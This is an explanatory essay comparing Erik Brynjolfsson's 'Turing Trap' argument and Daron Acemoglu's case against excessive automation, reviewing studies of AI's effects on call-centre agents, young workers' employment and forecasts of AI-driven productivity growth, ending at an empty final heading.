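# Daron Acemoglu and Erik Brynjolfsson on augmentation, the Turing Trap and AI productivity

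## What is the Turing Trap, and what evidence has Brynjolfsson added since?

Erik Brynjolfsson and Daron Acemoglu are economists who study how new technology affects work and incomes. Brynjolfsson directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University, and Acemoglu is a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both think companies and researchers focus too much on using artificial intelligence (AI) to replace people and too little on using it to make them more capable. They disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘It’s not going away’*, for Fortune, that they had been arguing about it in public for months.

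In their debate, automation means using machines to do tasks that people did before. Augmentation means using machines to help people do existing work better, or do things they could not do before. The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, while total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs, capital as well as labor. If a bakery buys a second oven and bakes 20 percent more bread in the same working hours, its labor productivity rises by 20 percent, but its TFP rises by less because part of the extra bread is attributed to the extra oven.

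Labor productivity is output divided by labor, so it can rise because output grows or because labor shrinks. At a Davos panel in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Preventing Jobless Growth* (2026), Brynjolfsson observed that some people look only at the numerator and others only at the denominator. Much of his work on AI concerns which of the two changes will happen.

### From bargaining power to political power

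In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machine intelligence by whether a machine could imitate a person so well that its answers were indistinguishable from a human's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argued that imitation had since become the explicit or implicit goal of thousands of researchers and entrepreneurs, and that an excessive focus on it was dangerous. He used the term "human-like AI" for systems that match or imitate human abilities. He avoided "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions, and a 1970s pocket calculator already outperforms every human on some of them, such as multiplication.

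Brynjolfsson argues that machines raise wages when they make workers more productive. An employer will pay far more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel, because the bulldozer makes each hour of work more valuable. Brynjolfsson thinks this kind of augmentation has mattered much more than automation over most of the past two centuries, and he points to median wages, which have grown more than tenfold since 1820. Augmentation can also increase employment. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers per hour, and demand for air travel rose so much that airlines employed more pilots. But when a machine can replace the worker, the employer has an alternative, so the worker has less bargaining power and more of the gains go to the machine's owner.

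The essay then turns to knowledge. No one person can know everything that even a medium-sized business needs to know, so companies have had to rely on knowledge held by many people, which an employer cannot own. Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can foresee everything. Whoever controls an asset essential to the business therefore has more bargaining power over whatever the contract leaves open, and can command a higher income and a voice in decisions. Once a company has digitized the knowledge, it can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place, and bargaining power can shift from the workers to the company.

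A fully automated economy could in principle share its output with everyone, including people whose work it no longer needed. But those people would depend on the technology's owners and have little to bargain with if the owners later changed the terms.

Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because the people at the bottom lose their income and then the means of winning it back. As long as production depends on them, they can strike or hold out for better pay, even if inequality has risen a great deal. In the Turing Trap they lose that bargaining power. He describes an equilibrium, a state that persists because the only people able to change it have no reason to.

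Brynjolfsson argues for this political step mostly by analogy with free trade. Economists proposed that countries open their markets and compensate the workers who lost out, but he says the winners reneged on the compensation as they gained power. The precedent shows how a promise to redistribute can fail. It fits the rest of his argument less well, because the losers from trade still had political power. He says himself that their anger fed a populist backlash that brought in tariffs. For workers to be trapped in the way he describes, automation would have to weaken them politically much more than trade did.

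### Why imitation also creates less value

Brynjolfsson's second objection to human-like AI would hold even if its owners shared all the money it made. He asks the reader to imagine that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that automated every task the Greeks did, from herding sheep and weaving tunics to repairing carts and chanting over the sick. Labor productivity would have soared and the Greeks would have had lives of leisure. But they would not have had anything like modern living standards or medicine, because goods such as clay pots have limited value even when they are free. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from new goods and services, which required new kinds of work. He notes that about 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

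Brynjolfsson makes the same point about retailing. If Jeff Bezos had replaced the cashiers in existing bookstores with robots, he might have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how customers find, judge and buy books.

The Greek example depends on a fixed list of tasks that does not include invention. Machines that could imitate every human ability could also do research, and might invent the new goods themselves. So the thought experiment is a good argument against automating today's jobs one at a time, but a much weaker one against human-like AI that can discover things. The bargaining-power argument does not depend on leaving out invention, and it gets stronger as machines become more capable.

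### Who favors automation, and why

Brynjolfsson argues that markets won't necessarily choose augmentation even if it is worth more, because they reach efficient outcomes only under conditions that AI violates. A company that replaces its workers does not bear all of the resulting harm, some of which falls on the workers' families and towns. He cites rising deaths from suicide, drugs and alcohol as an example of what can follow when work disappears. He also finds that technologists, businesspeople and policymakers each have their own reasons to favor automation.

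Existing human skills are convenient research targets for technologists. A professor who assigns a student to replicate one knows in advance that the task is possible and useful, which is hard to know about something neither people nor machines have ever done. But replicating a human skill can be harder than building a machine for a new task. People evolved over millions of years to comfort babies and walk through cluttered forests, while machines are far better than people at etching millions of transistors onto silicon.

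Managers like automation because they can swap a machine into a known task and measure the saving, without redesigning the business around it. Labor is also the largest cost at almost every company. In an interview for McKinsey's *Is the AI productivity story at a turning point?*, Brynjolfsson recalled a chief financial officer who planned to measure the return on AI better by asking how many positions each department had cut. But whole jobs are hard to automate. In the essay, Brynjolfsson notes that a radiologist has 26 tasks besides reading mammograms, and cites his 2018 study of 950 occupations, which found none in which machine learning could do every task. The study predates the current generation of AI systems.

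Policymakers encourage automation through the tax code. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit. The first uses AI to augment a thousand workers. It owes corporate and payroll taxes, and its workers owe income and payroll taxes. The second employs nobody, so it may owe the same corporate tax, but no one owes payroll tax or income tax on wages. As an illustration, if the thousand workers earned $100,000 each and all the taxes on their wages came to 30 percent, the government would collect $30 million more from the first venture and its workers than from the second.

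The example is not quite a fair comparison, because the first venture generates $1.1 billion in profits and wages together and the second generates $1 billion. The first would therefore owe more under any tax that treated all income alike. The difference in tax rates, which the essay also gives, tilts the choice. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 percent on labor income and 20 percent on long-term capital gains, and owners could defer the tax on gains until they sold the asset, or avoid it entirely by leaving the asset to their heirs. Brynjolfsson would tax the two kinds of income equally or even favor wages, which is close to a remedy Acemoglu has proposed.

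Brynjolfsson does not oppose automation itself, which he says raises productivity and takes over much dangerous and dull work. He wants to remove the excess incentives to automate, but writes that "the solution is not to slow down technology."

### The call-centre study

The essay came out months before ChatGPT, and its evidence was largely historical. Brynjolfsson has since studied generative AI in workplaces. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant to help them in customer conversations. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet.

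Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and lower-skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality. In an earlier working paper of the same title, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used a slightly different sample and estimated an average gain of 14 percent and a gain of 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents. Acemoglu later used those results as an input to a productivity forecast.

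This is augmentation by the definitions above, because people stay in the job and do it better. The reason it works is more awkward for Brynjolfsson's argument in *The Turing Trap*. An early abstract of *Generative AI at Work* reported suggestive evidence that the model spreads the "potentially tacit knowledge of more able workers", which is skill that people learn through practice and cannot easily write down. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, interprets the result similarly, and its own evidence suggests that AI can disrupt the work of top agents.

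A tool that learns from skilled agents' conversations does, then, appear to do what Brynjolfsson warned about in the essay. The best agents' way of handling a difficult customer used to be known only to them. Now the company can give a version of it to recruits in their first week, and it loses less if one of those agents resigns. The tool augments novices, but it also weakens experts' control over knowledge the business needs. Whether the experts end up worse off depends on pay and on who owns the model, and the number of issues resolved per hour measures neither. Brynjolfsson conceded in 2022 that most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, as this one does.

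### Young workers in the payroll data

The call-centre study measured people who already had jobs. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study who gets hired. Its main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could plausibly affect and divides them into five groups.

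Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs have not been leaving or losing them at a higher rate.

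Earlier versions of the paper led with a different statistic. The November version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025) reported a 16 percent relative decline after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. On the simpler measure the authors now prefer, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so the proper comparison over time is 15 percent to 19 percent. The firm-adjusted estimates still show a relative decline, but they have been more sensitive to changes in how the team processes the data.

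The study is linked to the 2022 essay by its contrast between automating and augmenting uses of AI. It uses an index from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, which classifies conversations with Claude as automating or augmenting a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell in the occupations where automating use was most common, but found no such pattern where augmenting use was most common. In a regression that included both measures and overall usage, one standard deviation more automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower for workers aged 22 to 25. One standard deviation more augmentation was associated with growth 2.4 points higher for those aged 41 to 49. When the researchers simply sorted occupations by augmentation using newer releases of the index, the results were more mixed.

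These results fit the first step of the Turing Trap, in which substitutes for labor hurt workers. The essay's main prediction was lower wages, but so far employment has adjusted and base pay has hardly changed. The study doesn't address the later steps, which concern ownership of knowledge and political power.

Novices gained the most in the call centre, while young people in exposed occupations, including customer service, are finding fewer openings. These findings are compatible because higher productivity can reduce the number of workers a company needs. If each agent resolves 15 percent more issues and customers raise no more issues than before, the company needs about 13 percent fewer agent-hours. Employment can still rise if demand grows enough, as it did for pilots when air travel grew, but complaints about a product may not grow that much.

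Critics have offered other explanations for the decline, prominently higher interest rates. Lichtenberg reported that economists at Google held this view, because higher rates make expansion more expensive and so discourage hiring. In an Economic Innovation Group paper, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) also doubted that AI could have caused the early decline, because companies across the country would have had to install secure systems, redesign their work and change their staffing almost at once.

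Brynjolfsson answered that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, have the least exposure to AI. He and his colleagues estimate a gap in young workers' employment growth of 17.9 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, and controlling for sensitivity to interest rates only reduces it to 17.8. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked. This partly answers the objection that AI adoption was too slow to explain the decline, since that objection is weaker for a decline in 2026 than for one in early 2023. However, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues acknowledge that some divergence between the occupations predates ChatGPT.

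Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and his coauthors control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the gap falls to 9.1 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work reduces it to 8.0 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They suggest that education may be the channel through which AI acts, since colleges teach the kind of written, standardized knowledge that language models reproduce well. That is plausible, but the payroll data cannot separate this effect from another shock that hurt graduate occupations in the same years. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have estimated the effect of AI.

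Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a national household survey and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but fell outside the official definition of unemployment. A graduate who fails to find work as a programmer and takes a job less exposed to AI would add to the gap in the payroll data but would not count as unemployed.

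In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they "do not see widespread, economy-wide job displacement associated with AI". Total employment in the ADP sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

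## How does Acemoglu's case against automation compare with Brynjolfsson's?

Acemoglu starts from a model he built with the economist Pascual Restrepo, in which production is a set of tasks. Making a car takes tasks such as design, engineering and assembly. A company gives each task to labor or to capital (machines and software), whichever costs less. People keep some tasks only because nobody yet knows how to build a machine for them. Automation expands the set of tasks that machines can do.

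In *Navigating the Future of Work* (2024), a joint report to which Brynjolfsson, Thierer and Acemoglu each contributed an essay, Acemoglu explained why automation can disappoint. A technology that makes workers better at everything they do saves money on all their tasks, and they keep the tasks. Automation saves money only on the tasks that machines take over, and only to the extent that the machine is cheaper than the worker. This saving is the productivity effect. The displacement effect works against it, because workers lose tasks and have to look for others, which can push wages down. Whether wages rise or fall, labor's share of income falls. New tasks in which people have an advantage over machines can raise it again.

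### How cheap the machine has to be

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on the size of the saving. Suppose the amount of capital and the number of workers are fixed, and everyone who loses a task finds other work. Suppose also that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form, meaning each task takes a constant share of total spending however cheap it becomes. If labor receives 60 percent of income and machines take over tasks worth 1 percent of income, labor's share falls to 59 percent.

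The average wage is labor's share times output, divided by the number of workers. The fall in labor's share from 60 to 59 percent would cut wages by 1.7 percent if output stayed the same. But output grows by a factor of (1/c)^0.01, where c is the machine's cost as a fraction of the worker's. If the machine is 10 percent cheaper than the worker, output rises by about 0.1 percent and wages fall by about 1.6 percent. If it is 90 percent cheaper, output rises by about 2.3 percent and wages rise by about 0.6 percent. Wages stay the same when the machine is a little over 80 percent cheaper.

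Acemoglu calls automation "so-so" when it is barely cheaper or better than the workers it displaces, as in the 10 percent case. It is worse for wages than highly productive automation because it takes the same tasks from workers without making the economy much richer. In his 2024 essay, he judged that the previous 40 years had brought more bad automation than good and predicted that AI would continue the trend, though the technology didn't make this inevitable.

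The more optimistic result depends heavily on the Cobb-Douglas assumption, under which spending on a task stays constant when its cost falls. If the cost falls by 90 percent, the economy then does ten times as much of the task. If people wanted no more of it than before, the saving would be only 0.9 percent of total costs. Brynjolfsson in effect objects to that assumption when he points out that clay pots have limited value even when they are free.

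The example also describes an average, and Acemoglu is at least as concerned with who loses. He and Restrepo compared 500 demographic groups in the United States and found that since 1980 real wages had grown least in the groups that lost the most tasks to automation. They estimate that automation explains about 70 percent of the inequality between groups since then. The Economist had suggested that an economy with fewer checkout attendants might employ more massage therapists. Acemoglu replied that official projections showed the country losing more than ten times as many cashiers as it would gain massage therapists, and that a displaced cashier would not necessarily make a good massage therapist.

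### Machine usefulness and pro-worker AI

In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and fellow MIT economist Simon Johnson proposed that computing aim for "machine usefulness". They would judge machines by how much they help people rather than how well they match human abilities. By that standard, a program that helps a nurse spot a dangerous drug combination is a success even if nobody could mistake it for a person.

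In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) identify which technologies would meet a similar aim. They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is hard to achieve because expertise commands high pay only if it is scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards, whose job almost any able-bodied adult can learn in a few days, typically earn about $40,000 a year, while controllers earn about $145,000.

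The authors sort technologies into five types, mostly with examples from electrical work:

| Type of technology | Example | Value of expertise | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor-augmenting: workers do their existing tasks better | Electric cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
| Capital-augmenting: existing machines improve | Lighter, faster cable stripper | Could rise or fall | Little change |
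| Automation: machines take over tasks | Cable-installing robot | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-leveling: less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood-oxygen meter | Rises for entrants, may fall for experts | Unclear |
| New task-creating: people do work that did not exist | Ethernet and fiber-optic networks | Rises | Rises |

Acemoglu and colleagues count only technologies that create new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker, and they credit such tasks with most of labor's resilience. Labor's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite extensive automation. It has fallen more recently, and in manufacturing it dropped from 74 percent of value added in 1981 to 46 percent in 2016. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which displaced factory and office workers often lacked the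 education to enter.

This standard is much stricter than Brynjolfsson's idea of augmentation, which includes helping people do their existing work better. One example is the call-centre assistant he studied, an approach he called "a win in terms of effectiveness, efficiency, and equity" in his 2024 essay. Under the 2026 classification, the assistant would be expertise-leveling, and the best agents could be worse off.

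Acemoglu and colleagues still think AI is well suited to working with people. An automated system has to be nearly flawless to run unsupervised, while a tool for an expert can be wrong sometimes and still help, as a stethoscope helps a doctor. That argument will weaken as AI becomes more reliable. A tool that creates new tasks would remain valuable to workers for longer, but even Acemoglu and colleagues give few examples of such tools. They only tentatively count software that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions as pro-worker. It is pro-worker if it lets examiners make comparisons that were previously impossible, but it may just save labor if it only speeds up their existing searches.

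### What they agree on

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson both think the aim of matching and replacing people has led AI research astray. In the joint report, Acemoglu wrote that they had published papers on the harm done by the Turing test at around the same time, "without coordination", and had reached the same conclusion from different perspectives. His was *The Turing Test Is Bad for Business*, a 2021 Wired article written with the computer scientist Michael Jordan and the economist Glen Weyl.

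Both also blame the tax code. Acemoglu puts the gap between marginal tax rates on labor and capital at 20 percentage points, and Brynjolfsson points out in the same report that the rates were equal in 1986. They cite the same finding about occupations that did not exist in 1940.

"Erik and I actually agree on many things," Acemoglu told Lichtenberg in August 2026 (*Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*). He was pleased that Brynjolfsson increasingly wanted to redirect AI toward complementing people, which Acemoglu said had been his own "bugbear for almost two decades". He also called Brynjolfsson the main scholar showing the potential job losses from AI, referring to the payroll research on young workers.

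### Where they differ

Brynjolfsson objects that automation only makes existing goods cheaper, while Acemoglu argues that the savings are often small. Better AI would therefore affect their arguments differently. If machines became 90 percent cheaper than the workers they replaced, Acemoglu would have less reason to worry about average wages, but Brynjolfsson could still object that the economy was making the same goods. If AI began inventing new goods, Brynjolfsson's objection would weaken, but Acemoglu would still ask whether making them created work for people. Acemoglu and colleagues have since come close to Brynjolfsson's argument, writing that incremental automation is "somewhat overrated" and that the most important innovations create new capabilities.

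Brynjolfsson and Acemoglu still differ over Amazon. Brynjolfsson admires the company for reinventing bookselling, while Acemoglu and colleagues focus on the more than 1.5 million jobs it created between 2000 and 2024. These jobs show that an invention can transform an industry without making its workers' skills scarce. Most were in warehouses and delivery, paid little because people could learn them quickly, and are now targets for automation themselves.

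They also give different accounts of why companies automate too much. Brynjolfsson treats workers' loss of bargaining power as a result of automation, while Acemoglu thinks it can be a motive. If workers know how to make a highly profitable product, they can demand a share of the profit, which gives managers a reason to make them replaceable. A company might even choose a machine that lowers its total output, as long as shareholders and managers gain more from their larger share than they lose from the lower output. Acemoglu and Restrepo have found evidence that companies aim automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium.

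Their remedies follow from these accounts. Brynjolfsson wants to remove the tax advantage of capital and then let "millions of managers and technologists" decide. Besides equal tax rates on capital and labor, he suggests a value-added tax, which treats investment decisions more evenly. But if managers automate partly to weaken their workers, a neutral tax code won't stop them.

Acemoglu and colleagues list nine policies, including the tax change. They would direct public spending on health care and education toward tools that support nurses and teachers, and fund research and prizes with the same aim. They want more AI experts in government, stricter antitrust enforcement and a say for workers in how employers use AI. They would also protect workers whose employers train AI on their expert performance, as happened with the call-centre assistant. They would loosen professional licensing so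 that a nurse with good tools could do more of what doctors do. Acemoglu's July 2026 essay *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, which the Chinese website Huxiu (2026) republished in translation, gives a shorter list: equal taxes on labor and capital, subsidies for demonstration projects, a tax on digital advertising, and a market in which experts could sell high-quality data.

Acemoglu's biggest addition to Brynjolfsson's case is worker voice. He argues that hostile relations with American unions can drive employers to automate, while German unions and works councils encourage automation alongside training, so that blue-collar workers can become technicians. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, found the international comparison compelling because countries where labor had more power made different choices about technology and still had globally competitive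 businesses. That suggests companies have some freedom to choose how they use technology, though countries differ in many other ways.

Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson differ less over research priorities. Brynjolfsson has also called for replacing the Turing test with new benchmarks that measure what machines can do that people alone cannot. Acemoglu would support the change in priorities with public money.

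### When automation helps other workers

In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) object to both men's starting point. They argue that automating one person's task can augment many other people, so AI researchers' intentions are a poor guide to who will gain.

Their model, adapted from one of Acemoglu's, has a job made up of an expert task and an ordinary one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 experts can do both tasks, and each produces $100 of output in two hours and receives all of it as pay. Another 200 people can do only the ordinary task well, so they work elsewhere for $40. Then companies buy an AI system that does the expert task. Splitting the job between a person and a machine wastes some effort, but each person can now spend both hours on the ordinary task and produce $120 of output, of which $30 pays for the AI. If companies compete for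 every available worker, all 300 people earn $90. The experts lose $10 each and the others gain $50 each.

In Acemoglu's version, the experts are the only workers. Adopting the same system would still cost them $10 each, and there would be no other workers to benefit. The machine does the same thing in both versions, but they differ in who is in the labor market.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb offer taxis as a real example. London's drivers traditionally spent three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Phone navigation automated that skill and made it available to everyone. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber could then recruit almost anyone with a car, which opened the occupation to millions.

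American figures from Acemoglu and colleagues can be used to test the argument. The number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose 170 percent, from 288,971 in 2000 to 780,371 in 2018 (the paper's main text gives about 60 percent, which does not match its own counts). Over the same period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 percent of the national average, but their combined earnings rose from the equivalent of about 194,000 average workers' earnings to about 429,000. The rise in combined earnings overstates the benefit, since many of the new drivers gave up other work, and the fall in average earnings may overstate the harm if more drivers worked part-time.

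Acemoglu and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that ride-hailing was good for the entrants, who now vastly outnumber the old drivers, but they decline to call it pro-worker because it lowered the market value of drivers' expertise. The pay figures in the illustration support them on an important point, since everyone earns $90 only because workers are scarce. When almost any adult with a car can do the job, companies can fill it for little more than people earn elsewhere, and most of the gain goes to customers and the technology's owners.

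Their best reply is that the benefit to entrants, though real, may last only until the next round of automation. Navigation software left the driving to people, and driverless taxis are now automating that too. Automating an expert's task augments other workers only while part of the job still needs a person. If almost anyone can do that part, it gives workers little protection or bargaining power once a machine can do it.

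In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, Gans pressed the objection with an analogy to education. Schools also level expertise, because literate people earned a premium when few others could read and lost it when everyone learned. Yet nobody concludes that universal education is bad for workers. This is a fair criticism of the label, although the proposal to loosen licensing shows that Acemoglu and colleagues don't oppose leveling. The analogy is weaker on bargaining power, because people who learn to read can take the skill to their next employer, while a driver who depends on an app for directions can't take that skill to a job without the app.

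Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, goes further and argues that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy, not on the technology itself. Fertilizer does not take over any farm worker's task, but it reduced demand for farm labor because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper. Cash machines automated some of bank tellers' work but helped teller employment by increasing demand for branches. Tellers lost jobs later, when the iPhone made mobile banking possible and people needed fewer branches.

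If officials cannot know in advance which tools will help workers, grants and prizes for pro-worker AI are hard to award. Brynjolfsson's tax reform avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to classify tools. Several of Acemoglu's policies, including antitrust enforcement and worker voice, also avoid it. Tadepalli finds these policies coherent but would rather call them redistribution.

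Acemoglu and Gans also disagree about how much to steer AI in advance. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects their October 2026 Twitter debate on AI safety and democracy. Acemoglu argued that if AI is going to shape a democratic society's future, democratic institutions should decide AI's direction. Gans agreed that people in AI companies build their own choices into their systems, but he objected to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains. He thought it would stifle experiments and preferred to deal with harms as they appear. In health care and education, though, public agencies already pay for much of the work and influence which tools people use, so they will have to judge some of those tools before anyone knows their full effects.

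## Why do their estimates of AI's productivity gains differ?

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise American total factor productivity (TFP) by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Brynjolfsson told Fortune (2023) that he expected productivity growth to roughly double in the coming decade. Labor productivity had grown by about 1.5 percent a year since 2005, so doubling that rate would leave it about 16 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. The difference between TFP and labor productivity explains little of this gap.

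### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which he first circulated in 2024, relies on a result called Hulten's theorem. When one part of an economy becomes more efficient, total productivity rises by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. If bookkeeping makes up 2 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy can produce the same output with 0.2 percent fewer inputs. Applied to AI, the theorem gives:

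TFP gain ≈ share of GDP from the tasks AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu estimates AI's productivity gain by multiplying the share of GDP it will affect by the cost saving on the affected tasks. Tasks that AI could speed up considerably account for 19.9 percent of GDP, and he assumes that companies will find AI profitable for 23 percent of them within ten years, or 4.6 percent of GDP. On those tasks AI saves 27 percent of labor costs, and labor makes up 53.5 percent of the total cost, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade, or a little under 0.07 percentage points a year.

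The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues of the tasks that language models could speed up. The 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues, who studied where American companies would save money by adopting computer vision (software that interprets images) at current costs. The 27 percent is the average of a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang and a 14 percent gain in the early version of Brynjolfsson's call-centre study, so Brynjolfsson's own evidence helped produce the low forecast. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, which found a 55.8 percent gain for programmers, because he thought its task was too narrowly defined.

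Acemoglu then lowers his estimate of the ten-year gain to below 0.53 percent, because he expects AI to save less on tasks that are hard to learn. The early experiments tested easy-to-learn tasks, in which success is clear. Hard tasks, such as deciding whether to close a struggling shop, depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success for a system to learn from. The estimate would fall by about this much if a quarter of the affected tasks were hard and AI saved only a quarter as much on them as on easy ones.

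Acemoglu's GDP figures are higher than his TFP figures because better technology also encourages investment. If labor receives 60 percent of income and capital grows in step with output, a TFP gain of 0.66 percent raises GDP by 0.66 ÷ 0.6, or 1.1 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, gave Acemoglu's GDP estimate as 1 or 1.5 percent. That is the total after ten years, and some of it merely pays for the extra capital.

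### How the same formula gives ten times as much

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different inputs into Acemoglu's formula and got a gain of 6.8 percent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs and lets readers try their own. Replacing Acemoglu's numbers with Aghion and Bunel's one at a time shows how much each contributes:

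| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain after each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's original estimate | – | – | 0.66% |
| GDP share of exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Share of those profitable for AI | 23% | 50% | 4.3% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% | 6.4% |
| Labor's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 6.8% |

The full calculation is 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068.

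The largest change is in the number of tasks AI can affect. Aghion and Bunel took their 60 percent from a study that judged exposure by the abilities a job requires rather than by its tasks. The study did not measure shares of GDP, so they had to assume those were similar. They raised the profitable share to 50 percent because Acemoglu calculated his 23 percent by holding the cost of AI fixed for a decade. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 50 percent in ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they fell by half each year.

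Aghion and Bunel included the programmers when they estimated the labor saving. They also counted the call-centre gain as 25 percent, the level they said it settled at after three months, rather than the 14 percent Acemoglu used.

Aghion and Bunel's allowance for falling costs is hard to dispute. Their 60 percent is more doubtful, because the experiments measured savings on tasks that suit a chatbot, and they apply those savings to three times as many tasks as Acemoglu does. AI probably saves less on many of the additional tasks. Keeping Acemoglu's 20 percent and accepting the rest of their changes gives a gain of 2.3 percent over the decade, more than three times his estimate and a third of theirs.

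Some other estimates fall between the two. *Miracle or Myth?*, a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), allows for links between industries and estimates a gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points of TFP growth a year. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models three scenarios for the years to 2030 instead of making one forecast. On the Stone Center's conversion to annual rates, the modest scenario adds 0.12 points a year to TFP growth, the substantial one 0.51, and the extreme one 2.10, which is about three times Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

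### What newer models change

The experiments behind Acemoglu's 27 percent used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) repeats his calculation with gains projected from newer experiments in consulting, data analysis and management. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175.1 percent productivity gain and a 57 percent labor share, which comes to an overall gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

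This correction to Acemoglu's figure is much too large. The calculation leaves out the share of tasks for which AI is profitable, and that omission alone makes the result more than four times as large. It also treats a 175.1 percent rise in productivity as a 175.1 percent saving in cost. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done needs 36 percent of the original time for each piece of work, so the saving is 64 percent. With a 64 percent saving and his other inputs unchanged, Acemoglu's formula gives a gain of about 1.6 percent. This simple formula understates the gain from large savings, because people use more of a service when it becomes much cheaper. A logarithmic version, which assumes that spending on each task stays constant, gives 2.5 percent.

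Data on how people use AI suggest even larger savings. In *The AI Productivity Gap*, Adhikari (2026) compared Acemoglu's inputs with January 2026 data from Anthropic's index of Claude conversations. The tasks people used Claude for made up 18 to 20 percent of wages, close to Acemoglu's figure for exposed tasks. But people finished them nine to twelve times as fast with Claude, saving about 90 percent of the time. Anthropic calculated a productivity gain of 1.8 percentage points a year, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after allowing for tasks that Claude failed and for bottlenecks elsewhere in a job.

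Adhikari attributes almost all of the difference from Acemoglu's result to speed. But a 90 percent saving would raise Acemoglu's ten-year gain only to 2.2 percent. Assuming that AI is also profitable for every exposed task, not just 23 percent of them, raises it to 9.6 percent. Anthropic reasons that people who already use Claude for a task must find it worthwhile. That may be true of those people, but others in their occupation may not find it worthwhile.

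The speeds are uncertain because people tend to give Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, and because Claude itself estimated how long the work would have taken without it. Even so, Acemoglu's 27 percent is clearly out of date, and so is the assumption that the profitable share will stay at 23 percent for a decade. How far to raise that share depends on adoption. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most companies used AI lightly or not at all.

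### New goods and faster research

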